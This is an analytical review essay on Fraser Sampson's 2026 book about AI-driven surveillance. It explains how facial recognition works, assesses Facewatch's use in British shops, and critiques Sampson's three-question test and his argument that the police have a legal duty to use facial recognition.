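# Fraser Sampson's 2026 book on AI surveillance and the case for using it responsibly

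## The book, its author and the technology it discusses

*How AI-Driven Surveillance is Changing our World* (2026) is a collection of essays by Fraser Sampson, a British lawyer and former police officer who served as the United Kingdom's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The essays discuss AI-driven surveillance, which uses systems that automatically identify, search for or track people, whereas older cameras only recorded them. Many of the essays concern the police, and the main example is facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces.

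The technology is contentious in Britain partly because police began using it before Parliament had legislated for it. Forces in England and Wales have tried out cameras that check passing faces since the mid-2010s, relying on general police powers and a code of practice for public cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, in a case brought by the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges. Sampson took up his post in March 2021.

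### What the book contains

The book is a 162-page hardback in Springer's series Security Informatics and Law Enforcement. Booksellers list different publication dates in July 2026, with Wordery giving the 14th, the Taiwanese shop Tenlong the 23rd and Late Knight Books the 24th. The book has an introduction, twenty essays and a conclusion, averaging about seven pages each. No independent review seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

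Sampson describes the essays in *Remember Privacy?* in a post on Springer Nature's site for researchers. He says he wrote each one as a standalone discussion, in a non-technical and conversational style, for policymakers, engineers, academics and influencers as well as "concerned citizens". He is already gathering material for a follow-up.

Going by that post and Springer's description and contents list, the early essays deal with household devices, identity fraud and the decline of closed-circuit television. In one, about why China would want to hack a fridge, Sampson thinks the danger lies more in what an intruder could plant than in what an intruder could see. The middle essays are mostly about the police: whether they ever forget a face, where they should point their AI, and what has kept them from using facial recognition more. In the title essay, he considers whether the police may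 use what someone has confided to Alexa or confessed to an "AI-Jesus" as evidence. Later subjects include deepfakes in court, the right to go missing, and *molka*, the Korean word for secret filming with hidden cameras. In the last essay, "Welcome to Shrinkworld", Sampson observes that the state can now shrink a suspect's world to make an arrest, and he closes by asking how far it should be free to shrink everyone else's in the process.

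Springer presents the essays as an expansion of Sampson's regular column in Biometric Update, a trade news site, and several keep their original titles almost unchanged. "Policing and facial recognition: What's stopping them?" ran there in October 2024, and "Do robots have the right to remain silent?" followed in December with the tag "Ask Miranda", after the warning that American police read to suspects. Biometric Update also ran the columns that he expanded into the essays on convenience and security and on emergency surveillance. Sampson still writes for the site, and his more recent columns cover some of the same subjects as the book, including pandemic surveillance and "zoemetrics", his word for identifying or measuring people by any sign of life, such as voice, gait or heartbeat. The columns are good evidence of what he thinks but weaker evidence of what is in the book, since he may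 have changed his examples or his mind when he expanded them.

### The argument, and how much of it is Sampson's own wording

The book's overall case seems to be that AI-driven surveillance can and must be used ethically and accountably. This summary is a reconstruction that appears in neither Springer's description nor Sampson's post. In the post, Sampson presents the essays as answers to questions people have asked him, together with a few questions of his own and some "explainers". The collection is, "I suppose", a guidebook, he writes.

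Both accounts indicate the direction of the book's argument. On the police's use of facial recognition, Sampson wants readers to think about "what's been stopping them until now" rather than whether they should be allowed to use it. He also says that anyone tempted by the old reassurance that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to worry about has missed the point. Springer says the book is framed by three considerations: what is technologically possible, what the law permits or requires, and what society accepts. It links them to the design and deployment of tools that deal with "the challenges of accountability in law enforcement".

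The "can" in Sampson's thesis has fairly firm support in his earlier writing. In *Appointment of Professor Fraser Sampson*, Sampson (2021) said on taking office that he hoped to work with the Home Office on rules that would enable "the proportionate and accountable use of overt surveillance cameras". He also said he had helped to develop principles for the accountable use of AI by the police. He evidently believes such use is feasible, though his belief does not show that it is.

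The "must" is harder to trace. Its closest source is a book chapter, *Policing, AI and the New Surveillance Relationship* (2025), in which Sampson challenges a favourite saying of privacy regulators, that just because you can doesn't mean you must. He replies that this may hold for companies and private individuals, but for the police "what can be done, sometimes means it must be done", because the law may dictate it and the public may expect it.

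Sampson appears to make two separate claims. The first is that the police have a duty to use surveillance tools that work, which he qualifies with "sometimes". The second is that anyone who uses such tools must do so ethically and accountably. A force that never bought facial recognition would meet the second requirement but might still breach the duty. Sampson also holds the police to the second requirement. In the same chapter, he criticises them for keeping large numbers of photographs of people without convictions years after a court had ruled the practice unlawful, and he rejects their excuse that the database cannot delete images in bulk.

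### Sampson's career

Sampson joined West Yorkshire Police when he left school and later served with British Transport Police. He then became a solicitor specialising in policing law, conduct and governance, and wrote or edited several of the field's standard texts, including Blackstone's Police Manuals, which officers study for their promotion exams. From 2012 he was chief executive and solicitor to the Police and Crime Commissioner for West Yorkshire, the elected official who oversees the local force, and he went on secondment to the equivalent office in North Yorkshire. He drafted the oath that police and crime commissioners swear. He has a doctorate from Sheffield Hallam University on digital accountability in law enforcement.

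Sampson became Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner on 1 March 2021 and resigned in 2023. He is now Professor of Governance and National Security at Sheffield Hallam, where he works in a research centre on terrorism and organised crime. He also advises the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security on biometrics.

He is also a non-executive director of Facewatch, a company that sells facial recognition to shops. Biometric Update's *Articles By Fraser Sampson* lists the post beside his name, and he discloses it in a footnote to the 2025 chapter. The author biography that Springer supplies with the book leaves it out, so someone who read only that would take him for a former regulator turned academic. His columns include "Why retail needs biometrics – the cameras aren't working" and "Rebranding will not stop retail crime – biometrics might", which recommend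 the kind of product that Facewatch sells. His role there is a reason to look for support from people without a stake in the answer, especially where he writes about shops, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

### What the commissioner could and could not do

Parliament created the posts of Biometrics Commissioner and Surveillance Camera Commissioner separately in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and Sampson was the first person to hold both. The posts were joined because facial recognition is a camera technology with biometric capabilities, so it raised questions for both offices.

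The biometrics half of the job carried some authority. According to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *About us* page, the commissioner reviews how the police retain and use DNA and fingerprints, as well as decisions to keep them on national security grounds. A force needs the commissioner's consent to keep the DNA profiles and fingerprints of certain people it arrested but did not charge, and applies for that consent under section 63G of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

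The commissioner's role on surveillance cameras was to encourage compliance with the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, review how the code was working and advise ministers on changing it. Police forces and local authorities must "have regard" to the code, which in English law means that they must take it into account but may depart from it for good reason. This duty did not extend to private companies, whose compliance the Ada Lovelace Institute describes as voluntary in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner*. The commissioner had no power to inspect camera systems or take enforcement action against their operators, and relied instead on surveys of police forces, recommended standards for the industry, a certification scheme that let organisations show they ran their cameras properly, and reports to the Home Secretary.

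Facial recognition was not fully covered by either half of Sampson's role. The law let him make binding decisions about DNA and fingerprints but not about faces. Faces came within his remit only as something that cameras record, and there he could only advise. A House of Commons committee had already recommended in 2015 that the Biometrics Commissioner's responsibilities extend to facial images, as Sampson recalled in a response to the government's plans for data reform. In the same response he reported that most of the people he dealt with wanted better regulation, which might mean simpler and stronger rules "with powers of enforcement".

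So Sampson writes about accountability as someone who had no power to compel it while in office, at least over cameras. The present commissioner, William Webster, is in much the same position, though in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he welcomed a government proposal for a new oversight body with compliance powers.

### How facial recognition works

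In the 2025 chapter Sampson writes that an AI-driven device "knows it is looking for me". The device actually holds a list of numbers, and most disputes about the technology concern one of the steps from a face to that list or from the list to a police officer.

The process begins with a video frame or a still photograph. Software finds the faces in it, then rotates and scales each one so that the eyes sit in a standard position. If a face is turned away, blurred, badly lit or only a few dozen pixels wide, later steps cannot restore the detail missing from the image.

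A neural network then converts the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The network is a program that has learned to do this from a very large number of labelled photographs. During training, engineers adjust it until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of a nose, and one company's software usually cannot use another's templates.

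To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their templates. A common method treats each template as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppliers often rescale the score. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person, because that chance also depends on how likely the wanted person was to be there.

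Two photographs of the same person almost never produce identical templates, so someone has to set a threshold for how similar two templates must be to count as a match. If the operator raises the threshold, the system reports fewer false alerts, or matches to the wrong person, but it also misses more of the people it is supposed to find, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

The number of stored faces matters as well. Suppose that a comparison between two different people crosses the threshold once in 100 million times, and that the watchlist, the set of faces that a live system is looking for, has 10,000 entries. The software compares each passer-by with all 10,000, so the chance of a false alert is about 1 in 10,000 per person, and a crowd of 50,000 would produce around five. With a watchlist twice as long it would produce around ten, although nobody had touched the threshold.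 (These are round numbers for illustration. Measured error rates vary with the software, the setting and the people in front of the camera.)

When a score crosses the threshold, the system alerts an officer, usually by showing the new image next to the stored one. The officer compares the two and decides whether to act. This check is the main safeguard against a false alert, but it is harder than it sounds. The software picks out faces that resemble each other, so its mistakes tend to be ones a person would also find convincing. The officer also knows before looking that the system has reported a match.

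Police use this technology in two main ways. The first, live facial recognition, checks passers-by against a watchlist in real time. A force assembles the watchlist for a particular operation, sets up cameras in a street or at an event, and stations officers nearby who can stop someone within seconds of an alert. The system has to make a template of every face it detects, and nearly all of those faces belong to people the police are not looking for. British forces say they almost immediately delete templates that don't match anyone on the watchlist.

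Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored collection of faces for a match to an existing image. An investigator might have a picture of an unknown suspect from a shop camera, a doorbell or a witness's phone, and compare it with the photographs that police take of people in custody. The collection can contain millions of faces. The software commonly returns a ranked list of the closest candidates, and unless the operator has also set a threshold, it returns a list even when the suspect is not in the collection. The investigator has time to check a candidate against other evidence, which an officer in the street does not. But the candidate is not there to prove their identity with a driving licence, and may first hear of the match when they are arrested.

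Retrospective searches affect a different group, everyone whose picture is stored, which is why the custody photographs that the police failed to delete matter so much. The searches also depend less and less on state-owned cameras. Sampson notes in his chapter that most forces now respond to a serious incident by first asking the public for footage from doorbells, dashcams and phones. Some officers can also photograph a person in front of them and search the stored collection on the spot, which police call operator-initiated facial recognition. This is the same kind of search as a retrospective one, but the person is present while the officer waits for the result.

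## Three questions to ask of any surveillance tool

Sampson judges surveillance technology by looking at it from three positions in turn. The fullest account of this three-perspective test outside the book is in the 2025 chapter, where Sampson says the positions helped him to untangle competing arguments when he was commissioner. He defines them as follows:

- The technologically possible is what can be done.
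- The legally permissible is what must or must not be done.
- The societally acceptable is what people support or expect to be done.

Sampson complains that most people consider only one perspective. The police look at their legal powers, companies look at what a product can do, and ordinary citizens look at their phones. To apply the test, each of them has to consider the other two perspectives before taking a view.

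The legal question covers duties as well as prohibitions, so a police force could fail it by not using a useful tool. The social question covers what people expect as well as what they will tolerate, so it can also favour using a tool. The technical question is looser, because "what can be done" fits whether a machine can do something but not whether it does it well, though Sampson discusses error and bias under that heading.

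The questions overlap a good deal, as Sampson says. Cheap doorbell cameras made it normal to film the street, and once that was normal, the police began asking for the footage under laws that Parliament wrote with council cameras in mind. People also respond to one of the questions with an answer to another. For instance, the police respond to a legal ruling with a technical excuse for keeping unlawfully held custody photographs.

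### Earthquakes and street robbery

Sampson's usual example of a failure to ask all three questions is predictive policing. He writes that several Western police forces tried to predict street robbery with algorithms designed to predict earthquake aftershocks. In his August 2024 column *Remote biometric surveillance and policing*, he blames an infatuation with new capabilities. The forces started with what the technology could do, paid too little attention to where it might fit legally, and tried to persuade the public afterwards. He finds it ironic that they did not predict the damage to public trust.

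He does not name the software, but the description fits PredPol, an American product that the Los Angeles police used for most of the 2010s and Kent Police used from 2013 to 2018. Its mathematics came from work by George Mohler and colleagues, who published *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* in 2011. They had noticed that burglaries cluster much as earthquakes do. A burglar who succeeds at one house often returns to it, or to a neighbour's, within a few weeks. So they borrowed the seismologists' equation:

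λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected crime rate at place x and time t, and μ is the usual rate for that place. Each earlier crime in the sum adds a risk, g, which is highest close by and soon afterwards and then fades. The software calculates λ for small squares on a map and recommends that officers patrol the squares with the highest values.

The analogy fails because of how the data are collected. A seismometer records a tremor whether or not anyone expected it, but a crime enters a police database only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it. Officers who patrol a square will find offences there, the records for that square will grow, and the software may send them back. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed this risk in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by running the published algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. It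 directed patrols mainly to poor and largely Black districts, although health surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city.

Sampson leaves out some evidence in the algorithm's favour. In 2015, Mohler and colleagues reported field trials in Los Angeles and Kent in which patrols that followed the software's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed an analyst's forecasts had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. The episode is still a fair illustration of what happens when a force stops at the first question. But the forces hadn't settled that question either, so Sampson is too lenient when he treats the technology as possible and everything else as the failure.

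### Images of citizens and images from them

Much of what Sampson says about surveillance rests on what he calls a shift from images *of* the citizen to images *from* the citizen. The police once had to put up a camera to see a street, but now they can ask the public for footage. He concludes that where the police put their own cameras matters less than what they do with the data from everyone else's.

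The chapter gives examples of how far this might go. In 2024 the government of New South Wales announced BluLink, a tool that lets emergency callers stream video of an incident straight to the police. A British supermarket reportedly began giving its delivery drivers DNA kits so that drivers who are spat at can collect samples for the police. But after a fatal bus collision in Edinburgh in November 2024, the police asked people not to share their pictures of it.

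Sampson is most useful on a gap in the law. The surveillance camera code does not cover how the police should obtain, keep or use footage from private citizens. In older cases, when householders let the police watch suspects from their windows, the courts treated them much as they treat informers, because they faced the same risk of exposure and reprisal. Nobody knows how far that reasoning extends to people with doorbell cameras. Sampson's column *The future of CCTV and policing*, also from August 2024, raises the possibility that people will refuse to share footage. Some countries compel people to share it, but he doubts that Britain should.

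Sampson offers no figures showing that the police now rely on the public's footage more than on their own, and he says elsewhere that nobody can know how much footage the public holds. Some independent evidence suggests that police use of other people's cameras is growing. *The world's most surveilled cities*, a ranking by Comparitech, a company that reviews security and privacy products, reports that police in Bangalore have put more than 535,000 public and private cameras on a digital map, and that an official scheme in Lahore has mapped 400,000 private ones. In Los Angeles, the county sheriff's office can watch live feeds from 2,900 cameras that belong to other people.

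These examples also show a weakness in Sampson's phrase "images from the citizen", which suggests footage that someone has volunteered, like a clip a driver gives the police after a crash. A permanent police connection to a shopkeeper's camera is closer to an extension of the state's own network. The people it films are the subjects of the images whoever owns the camera, and they haven't volunteered anything.

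### Whether CCTV has a past

Council cameras start to look outdated if everyone is filming. In his post about the book, *Remember Privacy?*, Sampson goes further, saying that CCTV has no future and that "even its past is in doubt". He explains in the 2024 column that modern cameras are networked computers that take pictures, and are seldom closed-circuit and never television. More than 25 years of research has not settled whether cameras reduce crime, and all of it was done when cameras "just filmed things". He thinks it is reasonable to hypothesise that cameras able to look for a particular person will do better.

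Systematic reviews, which gather every sound study of a question and combine the results, support only part of this. The most complete one on CCTV, *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas, found 80 evaluations from four decades. Nearly all of these concerned cameras that recorded, or that a person watched on a screen, so Sampson is broadly right about the dates. He is less right to call the research inconclusive, a claim for which his chapter's footnote cites a review from 1999. The 2019 review found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. This modest effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime.

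The word "all" is also too strong. Number-plate readers are cameras that search, and in a randomised experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues tested them in two neighbouring parts of Virginia. Officers patrolled some crime hot spots with plate readers and policed others as usual. The researchers found no deterrent effect. The patrols were short and the readers few, so the experiment hardly settles what a network of face-searching cameras would do, but it does show that cameras can search for specific targets without reducing crime.

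If the old studies are about a different technology, they can neither support nor refute Sampson's hypothesis. The column's evidence for it is that retailers using facial recognition have sometimes seen incidents against staff fall by more than 60 per cent compared with conventional CCTV. It cites no study, and "sometimes" suggests these were the best results. In the review by Piza and colleagues, the effects were larger in schemes where operators actively watched the screens and the police combined cameras with other measures. That suggests the results depend a good deal on who responds to an alert. Sampson seems to accept something like this in his October 2025 column *Transplanting biometrics in police CCTV may create Frankenstein effect*, where he warns against adding biometrics to the old camera network as though nothing else had to change.

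### Counting cameras

Sampson calls newspaper lists of the world's most surveilled cities nonsensical. In his December 2024 column *Revealed*, he explains that the number of cameras per resident does not show how many of the cameras work, whether anyone watches them, or what happens to the pictures. It also leaves out doorbells, vehicles, drones, number-plate readers and satellites. Official counts are also poor. When he surveyed British police forces and councils as commissioner in 2023, most did not know how many cameras they had and some did not reply.

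The rankings support his point. Comparitech puts London twelfth, with 13.4 cameras per 1,000 people. The data firm Surfshark, whose list The National's *Revealed* reported, gives London 67.5 per 1,000. Surfshark ranked cities by cameras per square kilometre, with Chennai first and London the only city outside Asia in the top ten. NeoMam, a marketing agency that counted cameras available to governments, found that Washington had the highest density of any city.

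Comparitech is open about its methods, but they are not reassuring. It could not find reliable figures for individual Chinese cities, so it divided an estimate of 700 million cameras by China's whole population and applied that rate to every city. Beijing and Shanghai are therefore both listed at 494.25 cameras per 1,000 people. Within London, the City has 75 per 1,000 and the next borough has 11, mostly because the City has very few residents and many office workers.

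The counts do have some value, though. Bangalore rose to third place because the police had mapped existing cameras. A resident would have noticed no difference in the street, but the police could now find and request far more footage. Sampson wants people to notice this kind of change. He would prefer a list of the standards for holding each state to account to counts, and says his research centre is compiling one.

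### A shop that checks every customer

Facial recognition in shops is a harder test than the aftershock algorithm, because the technology works reasonably well, the law allows some uses of it, and violence against shop workers is a real problem. The leading British supplier is Facewatch, whose customers include Sainsbury's, B&M, Home Bargains and Budgens.

Sampson has a commercial interest in the answer. He is a director of Facewatch, and directors of British companies have a legal duty to promote the success of the business. He also dealt with Facewatch as a regulator. Biometric Update's *Former UK Biometrics Commissioner joins Facewatch in advisory role* reports that he discussed ethical practice with the company in early 2022, certified in March 2023 that it complied with the surveillance camera code, left office on 31 October and joined the board the next day. The campaign group Big Brother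 Watch objected that people in public oversight jobs should not negotiate contracts with companies they scrutinise. Sampson said he had taken steps to avoid a conflict of interest and was satisfied that none arose. Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner removed him from an advisory group shortly afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, digital ID advisory board changes announced in Scotland, US, Germany*.

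Facewatch runs live facial recognition at shop entrances. Its system deletes the templates of customers who match nobody, and a person reviews each match before staff receive an alert. According to Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands*, Facewatch says it issued more than 500,000 alerts about "known offenders" in 2025, more than double the previous year's total.

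"Known" means known to shops, whose staff supply most of the watchlist by uploading a photograph and a short account of an incident. The person need not have been charged or convicted. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post that draws on a 2022 legal complaint, Facewatch shared each entry with other subscribing shops within a set distance, which the complaint put at eight miles in London and 46 in very rural areas. A customer reported by one shop might therefore trigger an alert in another they have never visited.

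#### Is it possible?

Sainsbury's website gives the system's accuracy as 99.98 per cent, but it's not obvious what that is a percentage of. If it means alerts, 500,000 alerts a year would include about 100 mistaken matches. Whatever it means, the figure can only cover the software and the reviewer, and the documented cases show that things can go wrong in several ways.

In one type of error, the system matches the wrong face. The BBC reported in 2024 that staff at a Home Bargains in Manchester had searched a 19-year-old woman's bag and made her leave the shop, and that Facewatch later acknowledged the mistake. But in Byron Long's case, the system recognised him correctly. In April 2025 a member of staff at a B&M in Cardiff told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. A colleague had reported him for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had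 actually paid £7 for cat treats (Shipton, 2026, *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*). Facewatch suspended the employee who made the entry.

Warren Rajah was not on the list. The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error* reports that in January 2026, staff in south London received an alert about another man in the shop but approached Rajah instead and took away his shopping. He had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that it had no record of him. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both blamed human error. The software had not failed, but the staff are part of the system too, and a shopper treated this way is unlikely to care which part failed.

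By July 2025, at least 40 people had told the campaigners that a system had misidentified them or that shops had wrongly listed them, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Grocer* (2025). That number cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it includes only people who found the group and complained.

The better measurements come from New Zealand, where the grocery co-operative Foodstuffs North Island used facial recognition in 25 supermarkets between February and September 2024 and compared them with shops that did not have it. Its evaluators estimated that the technology reduced seriously harmful behaviour by 16 per cent, well short of the 60 per cent in Sampson's column or the 46 per cent fall in logged incidents that Sainsbury's claims. These figures do not measure exactly the same outcome, but a comparison group matters a great deal because shops tend to install such systems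 after an unusually bad period, and some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner published an inquiry into the trial in June 2025. The cameras had scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. About three in ten alerts were therefore not confirmed. But there was only about one unconfirmed alert for every 420,000 scans, so a supplier could truthfully advertise accuracy of more than 99.999 per cent.

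#### Is it permitted?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, told Facewatch in February 2022 that the company had failed to balance its own interests and those of its subscribers against the rights of individuals. In its closure letter of March 2023, the ICO (2023) listed eight provisions that Facewatch had breached, including those on fairness, how long it kept data, and information about criminal offences, but decided against regulatory action. Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner, explained that Facewatch had made improvements. It would concentrate on repeat offenders and significant offences, keep vulnerable people off the list and appoint a data protection officer. He added that the decision was no "green light" for the technology.

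Facewatch nevertheless advertised that the regulator had found it "fully compliant". In May 2023 the ICO told the company that the claim was misleading and had to stop, and Facewatch apologised and removed it. The ICO had warned in its closure letter that further incidents could reopen the matter, and by February 2026 it was asking B&M and Facewatch about Long.

Sampson's chapter sets a stricter legal standard than the regulator, the ICO, does. He writes that even outside policing, facial recognition is so intrusive that "nothing short of express informed and freely given consent" makes it lawful. Facewatch, the company he directs, relies on signs at the door. When the research firm IPVM photographed nine Southern Co-op shops that used the system, seven had small or obstructed signs and one had none, according to Biometric Update's *Sampson talks ethics with Facewatch as biometric privacy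 concerns resurface*. Walking past even a large sign would not amount to express consent. Taken literally, Sampson's standard would make Facewatch's business unlawful. It is more likely that he overstated the law, because the ICO accepts that preventing crime can justify the processing without consent.

The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) says lawful use in public places must meet "a high bar". According to Wiggin's summary of the guidance, *Personal data and preventing crime*, a shop must be able to show that facial recognition is necessary and that it has considered less intrusive alternatives. Tesco is trialling one such alternative at 40 shops, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror*. The company collects footage of thefts and serious incidents, and trained staff can then run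 facial recognition on stills from it, without scanning other customers. In 2021 Spain's regulator, applying the European rules from which Britain's derive, fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million because it considered live scanning neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Big Brother Watch (2023).

#### Is it acceptable?

Retailers have a strong case on this question. The British Retail Consortium estimates that shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents a year, and those affected are mostly low-paid staff who can't choose to shop elsewhere. Sainsbury's had the system in seven shops in January 2026 and by June was planning to expand from 55 to 200, according to Big Brother Watch's *Telegraph* (2026). But Asda received thousands of complaints about its own facial recognition trial, according to Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect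 on facial recognition to fight theft*.

In July 2026 Facewatch announced that its system would alert the police, within about four seconds on average, when one of the "worst offenders" entered a shop, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). In October it began testing a related service that sends case files to police forces, and SmarterArticles reports that it would not say which ones. All three questions need asking again once the police are involved. An employee's mistaken entry could now bring an officer to the shop, the officer would act under different legal powers, and customers who accepted the shop's own use of the system may not accept its use to alert the police.

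### When the answers conflict

Sampson has applied the test to supermarkets himself. In his April 2025 column *Caution urged as UK supermarkets check out facial recognition*, he writes that the possible, the permissible and the acceptable "must all line up". His warnings to retailers about choosing a supplier and about the stringent rules on biometric data are sensible. But he treats public opposition largely as a risk to the brand, and he does not discuss how a face gets onto the list, which is where Long's trouble began.

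"Must all line up" is at least a clear rule, since any one "no" stops the project. Elsewhere Sampson uses different rules. He argues that the law may sometimes oblige the police to do what is possible, which would allow a legal duty to outweigh public reluctance. In *Remote biometric surveillance and policing* he says societal expectation "will ultimately determine" democratic accountability for using the technology or declining to. In *Facial recognition for policing*, another of his columns, he urges ministers to weigh all three considerations but gives public expectation the most weight.

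The choice of rule changes the result. If every answer must be yes, Facewatch should have stopped in February 2022, when the regulator told it that it was breaking the law, and restarted only once it complied. If public expectation comes first, the wishes of a majority who want safer shops could override the interests of the few people the system wrongly identifies as thieves. Those people suffer nearly all the harm but are too few to affect an opinion poll. Legal rights are supposed to protect people in that position, so ranking public expectation above those rights seems a mistake.

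The three-perspective test also doesn't establish who decides what is acceptable. Shoppers can go elsewhere, but they have less choice when several chains use the same list. Retailers can judge the mood of their customers, but they also want to sell groceries and stop theft. Surveys are another option, with their own problems. Ministers may claim to speak for the public. Techdirt's *UK Commissioner Who Pushed Controversial Facewatch Tech Leaves Post* reports that while the ICO was investigating Facewatch, a Home Office official warned the regulator that the policing minister would write to the commissioner if the outcome was not favourable to the company. The warning put political pressure on a regulator deciding what is permitted, and the test provides no way to decide whether its view or the minister's view of what is acceptable should yield.

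Sampson may not think the test needs to settle disagreements about surveillance. He claims only that the three positions help people assess how much weight an argument gives each consideration and spot what it leaves out. The test is a good checklist for that purpose. It would have prompted the buyers of the aftershock software to ask about law and trust before they switched it on, and it reveals the gap in the rules on doorbell footage. But a supporter and an opponent of Facewatch could both apply it honestly without changing their minds.

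To produce a decision, the three-question test would need a standard of evidence for the first question and someone with authority to say no under the other two. The New Zealand trial had more of both than anything comparable in Britain. Foodstuffs compared the trial supermarkets with other shops. Each supermarket kept its own watchlist, limited it to serious offenders and left out children, and two trained members of staff had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The Privacy Commissioner found the trial lawful with those limits in place. Staff at a supermarket in Rotorua still mistook a Māori woman, Te Ani Solomon, for a thief and confronted her. Foodstuffs blamed human error, as Sainsbury's and B&M did in their own cases.

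## Whether the police have a duty to use facial recognition

A supermarket that dislikes facial recognition can do without it. Sampson thinks the police may not have that choice. He sketches the argument in the 2025 chapter and develops it in his April 2026 column *Just because they can*, and it is the main support for the "must" in his thesis. He doesn't number the steps, but they seem to be these:

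1. The police have a legal duty to protect people from certain serious harms.
2. The duty extends to using the means that are readily available.
3. Proven AI tools such as facial recognition are among those means, or soon will be.
4. The public expects the police to use them.
5. So what the police can do is sometimes what they must do.

Sampson is more cautious than this list suggests. In the chapter, he writes only that it "seems highly likely" that the available means will include AI-driven surveillance, "now or at some point in the near future". In the column, he grants that the police in England and Wales have no general legal duty of care to the public. He ends by saying that, in some circumstances, being able to do something "just might" mean having to do it.

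The fourth premise is weaker than the others. Public expectation may be a good reason for a policy, but it doesn't create a legal duty. Also, the source Sampson cites for this expectation is a digital strategy that police bodies wrote themselves.

He illustrates the argument with a question he asked in a BBC programme about live facial recognition on the railways. In his example, a child who has been groomed online is on the way to meet the abuser. If the police or the train companies could have used the technology to find the child but didn't, "would we forgive them?"

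### The Worboys case

Sampson cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD and another* (2018) as his legal authority for the duty. Between 2003 and 2008 John Worboys, a London black-cab driver, drugged and sexually assaulted female passengers. One of them, known in court as DSD, went to the police in 2003, but they failed to identify him. Another, NBV, reported an attack in July 2007. Officers quickly arrested Worboys but released him without charge, and he attacked more women. Early in 2008 the police finally compared reports of similar assaults, saw that one man was probably responsible, and arrested him within eight days. A jury convicted him on 19 counts. Lord Hughes, one of the five judges in the Supreme Court case, said Worboys had raped more than 100 women.

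DSD and NBV sued the police under the Human Rights Act 1998. They argued that article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, requires the state to investigate such treatment properly even when a private individual inflicts it.

According to the court's press summary, all five judges found for the women, but for different reasons. Lord Kerr, Lord Neuberger and Lady Hale held that serious mistakes by officers in a single investigation can breach the duty. Lord Hughes would have required a fault in the system, such as a lack of training, and thought there had been one. Lord Mance had doubts about the wider duty but accepted it because the European Court of Human Rights had affirmed it so often.

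One of the mistakes supports Sampson's argument, because it shows that the police can be at fault for ignoring evidence a machine has already recorded. Worboys had driven his taxi to a police station, and officers knew when he arrived and left, but nobody collected the CCTV footage, which would have shown his registration number.

Sampson reads more into the case than that. He writes that liability rested partly on the "means" available to the police. In the judgment, however, the word matters chiefly in a phrase taken from European cases, that the duty is "one of means, not of result". Under this duty, the police must make a proper effort but need not succeed. The phrase has nothing to do with equipment. The passage closest to Sampson's reading requires the police to take "all reasonable steps available to them to secure the evidence". A facial recognition search could be a reasonable step,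 but the judges did not have to consider one, and Sampson acknowledges that "DSD was not a technology case".

The judges also limited the duty to cases of serious violence and to "conspicuous or substantial" errors. Lord Kerr dismissed the idea that victims of burglary or car theft would be able to sue. He said the European cases did not allow courts to examine every choice of strategy, and whether to buy a surveillance system is surely such a choice. Lord Neuberger added that courts must consider the police's priorities and resources.

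Lord Hughes worried that the case would be used as Sampson uses it. He doubted that it was in the public interest for the threat of litigation to push the authorities to "ratchet up the surveillance of additional persons". Lord Kerr replied that this objection would be powerful if the duty had that effect, but that it did not. Either view makes the case an awkward basis for a duty to watch more people.

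### From a proper investigation to a particular tool

Suppose a stranger rapes a woman and a shop camera records a clear picture of his face. The police have software that could compare it with their custody photographs in minutes, but nobody runs the search, and he attacks someone else. After *DSD*, a court might well find that investigation seriously defective. Failing to run the search would be hard to distinguish from failing to collect the footage of Worboys's taxi or to send a DNA sample to the laboratory. Detectives use DNA testing so routinely that they would have to explain leaving it out, even if no law required it by name. Retrospective facial recognition is becoming routine in the same way, at least for serious violence, though a duty to use it could hardly extend to searching photographs that the police should have deleted.

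*DSD* is harder to apply to live facial recognition because it concerns crimes that have already happened, whereas the child in Sampson's example has not yet met the abuser. Sampson blurs this difference by describing the Worboys case as a failure to protect citizens, and Lord Mance warned against confusing the duty to investigate with the duty to protect. The European Court set out the duty to protect in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). When the police know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, they must take the steps within their powers that could reasonably be expected of them. In the same passage, the court added that the police must respect the limits that other rights impose, including the right to private life.

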